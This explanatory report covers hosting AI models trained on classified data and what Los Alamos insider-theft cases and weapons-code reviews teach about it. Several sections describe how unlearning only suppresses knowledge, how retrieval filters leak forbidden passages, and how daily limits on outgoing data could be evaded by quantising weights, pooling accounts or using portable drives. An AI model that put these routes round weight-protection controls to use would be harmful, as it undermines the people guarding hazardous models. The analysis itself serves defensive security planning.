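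Weights trained on secret text must also count as secret, because they may reveal the text and the legal definition of classified matter includes anything that does. A host could treat them as not secret only by showing that nothing secret can be recovered from them. The laboratories are still researching how to stop their model from memorizing, and Kotevska and colleagues say nobody has validated a way to measure such leakage at this scale.

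A reviewer also cannot remove secrets from the weights the way he would strike secret paragraphs from a report. Developers have methods for making a model "unlearn" a subject, but researchers have repeatedly found that these suppress the knowledge without erasing it, and that further training can restore it (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, *Capability-Gated Language Models*, 2026). The practical rule is to protect the weights as strictly as the most sensitive document in the training data.

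### Dividing one model among many users

A laboratory can lock its Sigma 15 documents in one cabinet and its Sigma 20 documents in another, but a model trained on both may give every user answers from both. The safe course is to admit only people who are allowed to read every document in the training data, and their number shrinks quickly as compartments are added. If a laboratory has 1,000 cleared employees and three compartments, each open to one employee in five, only about eight people would belong to all three, assuming the memberships are independent. Real memberships overlap more, but need-to-know also applies to individual documents outside any compartment, and hardly anyone needs them all.

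The laboratory could leave the compartmented documents out of the training data and lose what the model would have learned from them. Alternatively, it could let the model read secret documents without training on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reported in March 2026 that models on the US military's classified systems had so far only read secret data, and that officials were planning to let companies train models on it.

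A model usually reads documents through retrieval. The documents stay in a database, and when a user asks a question, software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Answering does not change the model's weights. The laboratory can therefore apply its existing permissions to the database and revoke a person's access to the documents the day she leaves a project. If the model had been trained on the documents, the laboratory would have to retrain it without them or revoke her access to the whole model.

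The risk of a leak depends heavily on when the software checks permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three designs. The strongest keeps a separate collection for each group of users, so a search cannot reach the wrong one, but storage and complexity grow with every group. A simpler design that needs less storage labels each passage and checks the labels during the search, which works as long as someone keeps the labels correct. The weakest searches everything and removes forbidden passages afterwards, so a single failure to remove one exposes a secret to the model.

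Measurements support this ranking, though some rest on little data. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which moving the permission check into the database itself cut leaks between customers from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. The difference is only about two queries, and zero leaks in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent. A better reason to trust the design is that the database never returns the forbidden passage. Using AI to decide who may see which documents works much worse. The filter in *ARBITER* (2025) was right 85 percent of the time on invented roles and documents.

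Strict retrieval still leaves a gap when a passage mixes facts the user may see with facts she may not. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap in *PERMIT* by adjusting the model's internal signals according to the user's permissions. On medical records with four roles and four access levels, between 0 and 2.5 percent of answers still disclosed forbidden information. A hospital might consider that rate for some records, but the upper end means one leak in every forty answers, which no weapons laboratory could accept.

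The bigger drawback for science is that retrieving passages doesn't teach a model the patterns it needs to make scientific predictions. An engineer can find the date of a certain test in one retrieved document. But a model that predicts how an alloy will crack may have to learn from thousands of measurements, and a few retrieved pages can't replace that training. Carlson adds that retrieval is of limited use to the weapons laboratories because they can't easily share the documents.

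If a model has to learn from compartmented data, the most reliable protection is to train a separate model for each permitted combination of compartments. Three compartments give eight combinations, counting the one with no compartments, and ten give 1,024. Each model would need retraining and retesting whenever its data changed.

One way around this is for the laboratory to train a general model on material that all its users may see, and then a small additional set of weights, called an adapter, for each compartment. When the physicist logs in, the system attaches only the adapters she may use. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes one such system, AdapterSwap, which can combine several adapters for one user. The number of adapters grows only with the number of compartments. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026)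 objects that many adapters are difficult to distribute securely and to combine while the model is running. Distribution would be less of a problem for a laboratory, which would keep all the adapters on its own machine.

Larger add-ons can hold more. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each data owner trains an "expert", a sizeable module of the network, on its own closed data, and an operator can later switch any expert on or off without retraining. Adding such experts to a general one trained on public data improved results by 41 percent on average. The data sets only imitated closed collections, but the design fits the weapons laboratories' problem better than averaging, which blends the three laboratories' contributions permanently. With separate experts, Los Alamos could withdraw its own, and a user without permission to see its documents would use a model that had not been trained on them.

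Someone with access to two compartments could still combine information from both and reach a conclusion more sensitive than either. Cleared people can do this with documents too, and classification rules address it.

Add-ons work when the dangerous knowledge comes from identifiable documents. If a model can design toxins because it is good at chemistry in general, that ability isn't in a separate module that can be removed. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from a model's shared abilities without degrading the model.

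Vanagas and colleagues tried to do so anyway, using one set of weights with a different setting for each user. They rebuilt a small language model so that they could turn down 84 parts of it independently, then searched for settings that would remove hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer attacks without affecting harmless subjects. The best settings looked good on the questions used for the search. On questions reserved for a final test, at least half of the effect disappeared, the setting for computer attacks had the opposite of its intended effect, and performance on related harmless subjects fell.

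Combining the settings mostly strengthened the restrictions, but two settings that each did little harm could together damage the model's general ability. The method also protects only against users who don't have the weights. For now, a host that wants to give a chemist the useful part of such a model without the dangerous part would have to rely mainly on checking her questions and the model's answers.

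## Los Alamos, 1999 to 2006: secrets lost from inside isolated networks

Clearances and need-to-know rules determine whom a laboratory lets in, but the laboratory then depends on those people to behave as they promised, and at Los Alamos some did not. In 1999 investigators discovered that Wen Ho Lee, a weapons scientist, had copied secret weapons codes to an unclassified network and to tapes. In 2000 two hard drives disappeared from a vault. In 2004 the director shut down the whole laboratory over two disks that were reported missing but had never existed. In 2006 police found classified files in a contract worker's home. None of the four cases began with an outsider breaking into a secret network.

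### How Wen Ho Lee copied the codes

Lee worked in X Division, which designed thermonuclear weapons and had the strictest security at Los Alamos. In 1993 the laboratory divided its computing into partitions. Only people with a Q clearance could use the Secure partition. The Open partition held unclassified work, and users could reach it over the internet.

The two partitions shared a file system, so the separation was weaker than El Capitan's. X Division scientists often moved unclassified files into the Secure partition to use its faster computers, and then needed the files back. A computer called Machine C returned them if they were marked unclassified.

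The weakness was that users labelled the files themselves. Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh explained the method to two Senate committees in *Statement for the Record* (2000). Lee saved secret files with the command "CL=U", which labelled them unclassified, then sent them through Machine C. He moved 19 files this way, each a bundle of many smaller ones.

A second safeguard was that scientists in X Division had no tape drives of their own in 1993 and 1994 and needed a computer specialist's help to make a tape. Lee instead made nine tapes of secret data on the drive of a colleague in another division. The colleague's computer could not reach the Secure partition, but the files were already in the Open one. By 1997 the laboratory had begun to let users attach tape drives directly to secure machines, and Lee made a tenth tape without using the Open partition.

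Livermore now requires two classifiers to approve every outgoing file, so users can no longer declare their own files unclassified. This procedure would have stopped the "CL=U" trick but not the tenth tape, which never went through an official exit.

A statement at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in September 2000 listed what Lee had taken: the source codes, the exact dimensions and materials of modern weapons, and results from more than 1,000 nuclear tests. He had both the programs and the records needed to check them. Stephen Younger, who ran nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" if someone who knew how to use them got hold of them. Lee's defence argued the material was already public, though its experts conceded they had not examined the tapes.

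The computer system recorded every transfer under Lee's personal number. Investigators later used those records to reconstruct what he had done step by step, but for years nobody checked them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) says that the government learned in 1994 that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, but did not try to examine his computer. From 1996 the FBI investigated him over a different matter, a suspected leak about the W88 warhead. The Attorney General's Review Team, which examined the case for the Justice Department, found that Energy Department staff had seriously misinformed the FBI at the start of that investigation. The copying was discovered only in March 1999, when a search of Lee's office produced a one-page list of files.

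Los Alamos also failed to withdraw his access properly. In December 1998 officials barred him from his section of X Division, and over the following weeks he tried 18 times, without success, to enter it. But nobody had told the computer help desk, which reactivated his account in January when he asked. He then deleted files, and when backup copies remained, the help desk explained how to delete those too. The host of a hazardous model would have to immediately tell everyone who can grant access when someone loses it.

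### The plea and the missing tapes

A grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts in December 1999, and the government held him in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, admitting that he had knowingly kept a tape of national defence information outside the secure area. Prosecutors dropped the other 58, and he went free the same day, sentenced to the 278 days he had already served.

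According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Judge James Parker told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and that 278 days in detention was not an unjust punishment. But Parker also said that the executive branch had led him astray about the danger of granting bail, and he apologised to Lee, who he said had been "terribly wronged" by the conditions of his detention. Parker noted that prosecutors had agreed to the release shortly before they were due to give the court a large volume of documents to review.

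Reno and Freeh replied that they had accepted the plea because it offered the best chance of finding the tapes. The judge had also ruled for Lee in a dispute over classified evidence, and they expected that a trial would force them to reveal weapons secrets. They defended the conditions of Lee's detention, and Reno told reporters, "I am not embarrassed" (Los Angeles Times, *Clinton Criticizes Justice Dept. Over Wen Ho Lee Case*).

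The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that Lee had repeatedly lied to investigators and that the investigation had been inept. It also wrote that his harsh detention was hard to reconcile with the government's delay of about nine months in arresting him after it learned of the copying. The committee found no evidence that officials had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. Lee had claimed selective prosecution, but his plea ended the case before the court ruled on that claim.

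The FBI found no direct evidence that Lee had given secrets to a foreign government, and he swore that he had never meant to. His reason for making the tapes remained in dispute. Seven of them were missing, and just before his plea Lee revealed that he had made copies, so there may have been 14 or more. The Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that the full truth would probably never be known.

Someone who steals a hazardous model might be just as hard to prosecute. The defence could ask for its own experts to test the model, to dispute how dangerous it was. The host would have to either agree, which would give more people access to the model, or refuse, which would weaken the case.

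### Two hard drives and two disks that never existed

The hard drives that disappeared in 2000 held information on disabling nuclear weapons. They belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to threats of nuclear terrorism. The laboratory kept the drives in a vault in X Division, but staff with free access to the vault did not have to sign for what they took. Staff noticed the loss in May, when they went to move the drives to safety from an approaching wildfire. In June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, in an area that searchers had already checked.

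Investigators never publicly established who had moved the drives. Recovering them could not prove that nobody had copied them, and a host that lost and then recovered a drive of model weights would have the same doubt. Reno and Freeh saw no connection with Lee's case, but they feared his lawyers would use the loss to argue that security at Los Alamos was generally lax.

By 2004 the laboratory was keeping inventories of its removable media. On July 7 that year, staff reported two classified disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student, and on July 16 the director suspended almost all work at the laboratory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reports in *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) that the two disks never existed. Staff had entered inventory numbers for them by mistake, and the employees responsible later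 falsified records to hide the error. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* adds that someone signed an inventory sheet although nobody had done the inventory. The laboratory dismissed two people and said that the mystery might have been solved quickly without the false sheet.

The laboratory had lost no secrets, but it could not show that. An inventory is reassuring only if people trust its records, and a single false entry led officials to suspect a theft.

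### The price of the response

The shutdown lasted from July 16, 2004 to May 27, 2005, though most activities restarted much earlier. Officials sorted 384 activities by risk. The 341 in the lowest-risk group, such as office work and unclassified computing, were running again by mid-August. Most work with nuclear materials or classified disks resumed between October and February.

Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, and NNSA gave an upper limit of $370 million, or between 6 and 19 percent of the laboratory's annual spending. The estimates differ mainly in how they counted labor. NNSA treated a department as closed until its last activity resumed, while Los Alamos counted only the share of work still stopped. For a department that cost $10,000 a day and had restarted nine-tenths of its work, Los Alamos would count $1,000 for that day and NNSA the full $10,000. NNSA also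 included more of the laboratory's overhead. GAO considered neither figure accurate because Los Alamos had not tracked how people spent their time.

Other sites also lost time and money. The Energy Department ordered every facility with such media to stop using them until it had checked its own stock, at a reported cost of $13.2 million. Livermore probably lost a year on inspecting detonators for one warhead, partly because Los Alamos could not send it data stored on disks. The supercomputers at Los Alamos kept running for users at other laboratories, but its own scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September, and the simulation program missed three of its 13 milestones for the year. The scientists caught up partly by working overtime. Laboratory and NNSA managers said almost all programs had recovered by the end of September 2005.

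Los Alamos also reduced the number of classified disks, removable drives and similar items that could be lost. It had over 80,000 of them in late 2003. By moving their contents to secure networks and destroying the items, it cut the number to about 35,000 before the shutdown and 20,000 during it. Security specialists took charge of the rest in 20 central libraries, and the laboratory planned to go below 5,000. Moving secrets to the network leaves fewer disks to lose, but it makes the controls on each network user more important.

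The government also turned to polygraph tests, although they had given inconsistent results in Lee's case. In December 1998 a contractor's examiner reported that Lee had passed, and the FBI considered closing its investigation. FBI specialists later called the same results inconclusive at best, and after a second test in February 1999 the examiner judged two of his answers deceptive. The plea agreement acknowledged that experts might interpret any further test in conflicting ways.

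Los Alamos began giving its scientists polygraph tests, and Congress made such screening a requirement. The National Research Council reviewed the practice at the Energy Department's request and gave the example of a workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. In 2006 the department stopped routinely screening everyone in sensitive posts and limited the tests to narrower grounds.

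There is less evidence about the effect on staff. GAO was investigating costs, schedules and reimbursement, so it gives no figures for resignations or recruitment. It cites an internal report from 2001, before the shutdown, in which employees described excessive safety and security rules as an obstacle to their science. The shutdown gave them further reason to think so, because Los Alamos sent visiting researchers home from its magnet laboratory, some to foreign universities, and users lost at least 135 days of magnet time.

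An AI host should expect the same pressure to overreact. If it could not account for one drive, it might have to stop every user's work until it found the drive or proved that it had never existed. Scientists who depended on the model would lose working time even if nobody had stolen anything.

### A contractor's files, and the audits that followed

In June 2006, a new consortium that included the University of California took over management of Los Alamos, which the university had run alone for more than six decades. GAO links the change to management problems that the university had not adequately addressed.

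Four months later, police who had come to a home in Los Alamos on another matter found classified documents there, on paper and on a portable flash drive. The documents came from the work of a contract employee who digitized old records. She had a clearance and needed to handle them for her job. The laboratory's inventory listed the disks it knew about, but she could bring in an unlisted drive, and the Energy Department's inspector general found that staff had left open computer ports they should have blocked. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, and prosecutors did not charge her with giving the material to anyone. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) calls the case the latest in a series of prominent incidents spanning almost a decade.

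All four cases came partly from bad practices that managers could correct without giving up the secret network. Los Alamos could block ports, stop users from marking their own files and reduce its stock of disks. But the contractor took her files after the most expensive security review in the laboratory's history. Los Alamos officials also told GAO that staff knew the rules and found them too cumbersome, a problem that new rules would not fix.

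Later audits also give the reply only partial support. In 2009 GAO found that Los Alamos had improved the controls on its classified network but still had significant weaknesses, including in how it identified users, limited their access and monitored compliance. By then the laboratory had spent about $433 million over eight years running the network. In 2023 GAO reported that the Energy Department had still not carried out seven required measures of its insider-threat program, which dated from 2014, even though independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. These audits found weak defences rather than new thefts. The absence of another public case like Lee's is mildly encouraging, but the government might keep such a case secret.

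Even a well-run host would have some insider risk, and the risk grows with the number of users. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of taking something in a given year, the chance of at least one theft in that year is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Nobody knows the value of $p$. If it were one in 10,000, a host with 100 users would have about a 1 percent chance of a theft each year, and a host with 1,000 users about 10 percent. Over ten years, those chances would rise to about 10 and 63 percent. Background checks and monitoring may lower $p$, but giving more people access to a scientific model raises $n$.

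### Copying codes and copying weights

Lee copied more than 800 megabytes, which the Senate Judiciary Committee equates to over 400,000 pages. Each of his tapes held 150 megabytes, so he needed at least six. The downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days.

A large AI model is much bigger. One with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes, 2,500 times what Lee copied. It would have needed more than 13,000 of his tapes. If a thief has to send the weights over a network, their size gives the defender time, and AI security specialists have proposed limits on outgoing data for this reason. For a file of size $S$ and a link that allows $r$ of outgoing data per day, the transfer takes $S/r$ days. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, the times would be:

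| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| A one-page answer | 2 kilobytes | Less than a fifth of a second |
| The files Lee copied | 800 megabytes | 19 hours |
| A model with 1 billion weights | 2 gigabytes | 2 days |
| A model with 8 billion weights | 16 gigabytes | 16 days |
| A model with 1 trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 5.5 years |

The limit works well for the largest model because stealing the weights would take five and a half years. By then they would probably be out of date, and the host would have had all that time to notice the theft. Small models are poorly protected, including the eight-billion-weight model that the weapons laboratories trained together, and a scientific predictor for one field might be even smaller. The host could tighten the limit to 100 megabytes a day, so that transferring the eight-billion-weight model would take 160 days. That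 would still allow 50,000 pages of answers a day.

These times also assume that the thief cannot get around the limit. Storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, would cut the time for the trillion-weight model to about 500 days, though it would somewhat reduce the model's quality. If the host gave 50 users separate allowances of one gigabyte a day, someone who controlled all 50 accounts could move the full-precision file in 40 days, so the limit has to apply to the whole site. The host also has to control ports and drives as strictly as the network, because Lee and the contractor both took secrets out on portable media, and a two-terabyte drive now fits in a pocket.

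None of this stops a short harmful answer from getting out, because a user can memorize it. Even if she had to send it over the link, a daily limit low enough to stop one page would also stop all useful work. An inventory taken afterwards would not show anything missing.

The W88 investigation that first led the FBI to Lee shows how hard such a leak is to trace. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, press reports described the suspected loss as general but highly secret information about the warhead's weight, size, explosive power and internal layout. Much of that could fit on a few pages. Lee's copying, by contrast, involved hundreds of files and left records on the computers, so investigators could reconstruct it almost keystroke by keystroke. In September 1999, three years after the FBI took up the W88 case, the government had to start a new investigation into how China obtained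 the warhead information.

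## Plutonium ageing and the W76 warhead: how outsiders check secret simulations

The rules meant to stop people like Wen Ho Lee from taking weapons codes also stop almost all the world's physicists from checking them. Instead, the laboratories compare the codes with records of past explosions, Los Alamos and Livermore examine each other's work, and outsiders with clearances see some of it. Scientists have argued for years over how long plutonium cores last and over whether the W76, a submarine warhead, would work properly. Parts of both arguments became public, and they show how much an uncleared reader could learn.

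### Comparing codes with old explosions

The archive of nuclear tests consists of oscilloscope traces, film, chemical samples and written notes, and many of the people who made them have retired. In 2008 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, visited Los Alamos and Livermore to see how staff there used the archive.

A weapons code might calculate how many gamma rays a weapon gives off from one instant to the next, but the surviving record of a test may be the line that an oscilloscope drew at the end of a long cable. Physicists therefore calculate how the sensor, cable and screen would have changed the simulated signal, and so what line the oscilloscope should have drawn. They then compare that line with the real one. The National Academies (2009) approved of this method, partly because using it requires younger staff to learn how the old instruments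 worked.

When the two lines disagree, the error may be in the code or in the test record. The committee reported that the laboratories had found errors in the recorded data and in earlier analyses of it. Some designers' notebooks were missing, and some data had never left individuals' safes. Staff filed corrections beside the original documents but had no formal system for tracking them, so someone could rediscover an old error years later or miss it altogether. Records of the earlier tests had the most gaps, yet those tests were more likely to include failures, which help to show where a design stops working.

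A code can closely match a past test even if its physics is wrong, because designers adjust it to match. *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the National Academies committee's main review, describes the four "knobs" they adjust as stand-ins for processes that nobody understands in detail. Predicting a test that wasn't used to set the knobs would be a better check, but that test has to come from the same archive, and the designers may already know the result.

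### Two laboratories and a letter to the President

Los Alamos and Livermore use different codes and methods, so each can catch mistakes that the other would repeat when checking its own work. They are also rivals. Each worked with Sandia on a competing design for a new warhead, and NNSA chose Livermore's in 2007.

Comparing the two laboratories' work has exposed disagreements. After an underground explosion, chemists measured the fission products in the debris to infer how many atoms had split, and so how powerful the explosion was. The committee found that the two laboratories were doing this calculation differently and were trying to resolve the discrepancy. However, neither laboratory would notice an error in a record that both relied on, or a mistaken assumption that both had inherited from the same generation of designers.

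Their work feeds into a yearly assessment, which the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* describes. The staff responsible for a warhead analyse it first. Their laboratory then reviews the analysis at several levels, including by a red team, which looks for mistakes and has members from the other laboratories and from outside. The laboratory's director approves the result and presents it to the Secretary of Energy. Meanwhile, an advisory group reviews the same work for the commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, and the commander reports to the Secretary of Defense. The two secretaries write to the President about whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume testing.

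The Strategic Command group includes retired weapons designers, who know where to look for problems but spent their careers in the community they are reviewing. The committee considered adding more independent reviewers and concluded that an outside body could examine the laboratories' approach but could not do its own analysis of their results. Most people with the necessary knowledge work in the weapons program. The university researchers whom ASC pays to work on unclassified codes can't do that analysis either. The committee preferred to have the laboratories review each other more often.

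GAO, the congressional investigator that calculated the cost of the Los Alamos shutdown, is better placed to check management than physics. In 1999 it criticized the Energy Department's oversight of ASCI because weak planning and tracking made it hard to tell whether the program, then expected to cost about $5 billion, was on schedule. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) urged NNSA to refine its new method for assessing warheads and to manage it better. GAO was also concerned that the laboratories might be applying the method differently in important ways.

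### Margins and uncertainties

GAO examined a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU, which the laboratories began using in 2001. A nuclear weapon has to pass a series of thresholds to work. For example, the primary must release enough energy to ignite the secondary. The margin M is the gap between what the weapon is expected to deliver and the minimum it needs. The uncertainty U is the sum of the possible errors in those two figures. If M/U is above 1, the weapon should pass the threshold even if both figures are as far off as U allows.

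The National Academies' *Overview* of the method uses a detonator as its example. The detonator needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5. The engineers supply 150 volts, give or take 10. The ratio is then

$$\frac{M}{U}=\frac{150-100}{10+5}=\frac{50}{15}\approx 3.3$$

For a weapon that is ageing, the laboratories can turn this into a lifetime, which ends in the year when M has shrunk to equal U. Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, use this definition for plutonium. If the margin starts at $M_0$ and shrinks by $S$ each year, and the uncertainty stays at $U_0$, the lifetime is

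$$T=\frac{M_0-U_0}{S}$$

If the firing system loses half a volt a year, the detonator will last (50 − 15)/0.5, or 70 years. If the engineers can't rule out a loss of 0.7 volts a year, the safe figure drops to 50 years, even though the detonator isn't ageing any faster. A longer official lifetime can therefore come from better research as well as from better plutonium.

The way they combine the uncertainties matters too. Adding 10 and 5 assumes that both errors reach their worst values together. If the errors are independent, a statistician would usually take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 11.2 volts. The lifetimes at a loss of half a volt a year would be:

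| Starting margin | Uncertainties added | Uncertainties combined statistically |
|---|---|---|
| 50 volts | 70 years | 78 years |
| 20 volts | 10 years | 18 years |

The choice of how to handle errors makes little difference when the margin is large, but nearly doubles the answer when it is small. Hemley and colleagues give the same warning about weapons with low margins, where different ways of handling errors lead to different estimated lifetimes. Someone who reads only the final number can't tell which method the laboratories chose.

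### What the National Academies found in 2009

The committee judged QMU "a sound and valuable framework". The laboratories had long quantified their margins, and QMU required them to quantify their uncertainties too. Managers could then see which uncertainty mattered most and spend money on reducing it. The committee considered the ratio of margin to uncertainty especially useful for following one weapon over time, such as when deciding when to replace a bottle of decaying gas.

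It had serious doubts about the values of U. The codes modelled some physical processes crudely and left others out, including some that the staff suspected were important. The computers of the time were too small to run the best physics models at full precision. The laboratories used the same imperfect codes to estimate how much a result changed when they varied the inputs, and they did not separately estimate several other kinds of error.

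They had not agreed on what U meant, either. Some uncertainties covered one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, and others covered two. If the detonator's 15 volts were one standard deviation, a laboratory that used two would report 30 volts, and the ratio would fall from 3.3 to 1.7 for the same detonator.

A second ambiguity could matter more to a president. If an assessment gives a warhead a 90 percent chance of working, it might mean that one warhead in ten fails because of variations in manufacturing, or that the warheads are all alike and the designers are 90 percent sure of the physics. In the first case, using two warheads raises the chance of at least one success to 99 percent. In the second, the chance stays at 90 percent however many are used, because they all work or all fail. The committee wanted the laboratories to tell decision-makers which kind of uncertainty they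 were reporting.

The laboratories had also made little progress in using the method. In the 2007 assessment they explicitly applied QMU to only one threshold for each warhead, and a Sandia representative told the committee that his laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". In the National Academies' *Summary*, the committee also asks NNSA and the laboratories to write down how they apply QMU. The committee thought they could in principle approve a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was close enough to designs the United States had already tested, but nobody had a good way to measure how close a design was.

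Some of these criticisms must be out of date. El Capitan is more than 10,000 times as fast as the machine Livermore got in 2005, so the shortage of computing power has certainly eased. But faster computers don't provide data from new nuclear tests, and a code can still be wrong about a weapon that differs from the tested ones. Ageing plutonium might cause such a difference.

### How long plutonium cores last

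The plutonium core of a primary is called a pit. As the plutonium decays, it knocks atoms out of place and leaves helium behind, though the metal repairs some of the damage by itself. Rocky Flats in Colorado, the factory that made pits in quantity, closed in 1989, so how soon the United States needs a new one depends on how long pits last.

In 2006 Livermore and Los Alamos finished a five-year study of plutonium ageing. They used old test data, simulations and samples of plutonium, some of which they aged artificially by adding a form of plutonium that decays faster. They concluded that the majority of pits in most weapons would last at least 85 years. The work was classified, and the public got the figure from an NNSA press release, *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability Soon* (2006).

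Congress had required a review by JASON, a panel of independent scientists, mostly academics, who hold security clearances and advise the government. Laboratory staff briefed the reviewers, who included the physicist Freeman Dyson, several times between 2004 and 2006. The reviewers examined the reasoning rather than running the codes themselves. They found that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had ways of dealing with the rest. The figures of 85 and 100 years don't strictly conflict, since both are minimums, but neither NNSA's announcement nor JASON's executive summary explains the difference.

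In the public version of their review, Hemley and colleagues explain why they did not expect plutonium to swell, as some reactor metals do under radiation. They also report that old plutonium is stronger than new plutonium in slow laboratory tests, but that they did not know how this related to the violent compression inside a weapon. A physicist without a security clearance could compare these passages with published research on plutonium, but could not check the lifetimes, because the public version leaves out M, U and the rate of ageing for every warhead.

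JASON's next report on the subject was a short letter in November 2019. A Senate committee had asked for a full study, but the subject was too large for the panel's summer session, so NNSA, JASON and Senate staff agreed to start with an update. NNSA (2020) forwarded the letter to the Senate the following April. JASON saw no impending problem but said that the laboratories had not given enough priority to research on ageing, and that their codes might be "out of their domain of validity" when applied to aged pits. It urged the government to restart pit production "as expeditiously as possible" while the research went on. The specific findings were in a secret appendix, so public readers could not see most of the evidence for this advice.

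According to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026), the letter became part of the justification for NNSA's plan to make 80 pits a year at two sites. NNSA had adopted the plan in 2018, before JASON wrote the letter. NNSA's working estimate for the cost of one of the two factories, at Savannah River in South Carolina, is now $25 billion.

Congress asked JASON for the full study in 2024, and the panel dated its summary March 25, 2026. In July the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the production plan, obtained a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) reports that NNSA had blacked out all of the text, although the document was marked unclassified. The redacted copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) cites the exemption for privileged internal government documents. Classified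 information has a separate exemption, so NNSA was not claiming that the summary contained weapons secrets.

NNSA released the summary on August 7 and withheld the full report. JASON concluded in the summary that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes observed so far do not cast doubt on how the weapons would perform now. But it told NNSA to establish the capability to make pits, in case ageing causes trouble later. The panel called statistical studies based on historical data "difficult, and risky" and wanted outside experts to review them rigorously.

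Each side can quote the summary. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), a scientist at the group takes it to mean that ageing poses no risk to the existing weapons. That goes further than JASON, which described present performance and left the future open. Some opponents of the factories also doubt the long lifetime estimates. The Los Alamos Study Group (2023), which argues that ageing isn't the main reason for making pits, denied that anyone could say pits last "100 years or more". Each warhead's margin and how fast it is shrinking might settle the argument, but those figures are still secret.

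### The doubts about the W76

The W76 is a thermonuclear warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Its designers made it small and light so that one missile could carry many. Its outer case has to hold together for microseconds while the primary explodes inside it, long enough for the radiation to ignite the secondary. If the case breaks up too early, the warhead loses most of its explosive yield.

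The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, traces the dispute to a review of the W76. Richard Morse, a physicist who had led work on advanced bomb concepts at Los Alamos until 1976, returned in 1996 to help with the review. He started simulations and concluded that the warhead's case was so thin that tiny manufacturing flaws could cause dangerous turbulence.

*W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (Lewis, 2005) recounts how the dispute became public. At a meeting in March 2004, weapons experts suggested that the W76 might be unreliable. John Fleck of the *Albuquerque Journal* reported on the meeting, and two opposing letters followed, one from Morse. William Broad described the dispute in *The New York Times* in April 2005. A press report of the time, *Trident warheads unreliable*, quoted Morse as saying that the warheads on the submarines were "at best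 unreliable and probably much worse". Britain also had reason to worry, because its only nuclear warhead is based on the W76.

US officials rejected this, saying that the W76 "looks like a pretty good weapon" and that the United States had successfully exploded W76s before testing stopped. Everet Beckner, a senior weapons official, said there were no plans to redesign it but admitted that could change.

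Morse and the officials could both have been right about their main facts. A successful test shows that a particular warhead worked on a particular day, while Morse was worried about small differences between manufactured cases. To compare his claim with the tests, a reader would need to know how many W76s had exploded, how closely they resembled the ones on the submarines, how thick the case was and how much its thickness varied. All of that was secret. Secrecy also prevented Morse from publishing the simulations behind his public conclusion, and the officials from publishing test results that might have refuted it.

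Outsiders were left to judge motives, which are not evidence about the thickness of the warhead's case. Lewis noted that doubts about the W76 would be a perfect excuse for anyone who wanted to resume testing or design new warheads. NNSA was then starting a program for replacement warheads, and the W76 seemed to feature prominently in the argument for it. But officials who denied a flaw also had an obvious interest in having the country believe that its deterrent worked.

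The best public evidence came later, from another JASON study, *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009), which reviewed the programs that refurbish old warheads. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the study found no evidence that the changes accumulating from ageing and refurbishment had increased the risk to certification of deployed warheads. This is only partly reassuring about the W76, because Morse thought the design had been too tight from the beginning, and JASON was writing about changes since then.

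Outsiders found it easier to check a different problem with the W76, because an auditor can confirm a missed delivery date without knowing how the warhead works. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported in 2009, after a tip from a watchdog group, that the Energy Department had failed to deliver a refurbished warhead. GAO criticized the department for failing to manage the program's cost, schedule and technical risks.

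### Who chooses the reviewers

Defenders of this system can cite cases in which cleared outsiders gave their sponsor unwelcome findings. In 2006 JASON estimated a longer life for plutonium pits than the laboratories had, which weakened the case for replacing them. In 2009 it concluded that methods like those already in use could extend the life of existing warheads for decades, while officials were arguing for new ones. The Federation of American Scientists credited JASON with apparently stopping a wasteful replacement program. JASON's members saw secret material, and most had academic careers that did not depend on the weapons laboratories.

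Critics reply that NNSA controls too much of the process. Congress ordered the 2006 review, but NNSA wrote its six questions. NNSA also set the charge for the 2009 study, and it asked JASON to review QMU when it adopted the method. Laboratory staff give the briefings, so a reviewer might never hear about a problem that the staff have not noticed or prefer not to mention. NNSA then decides how much of the report to release.

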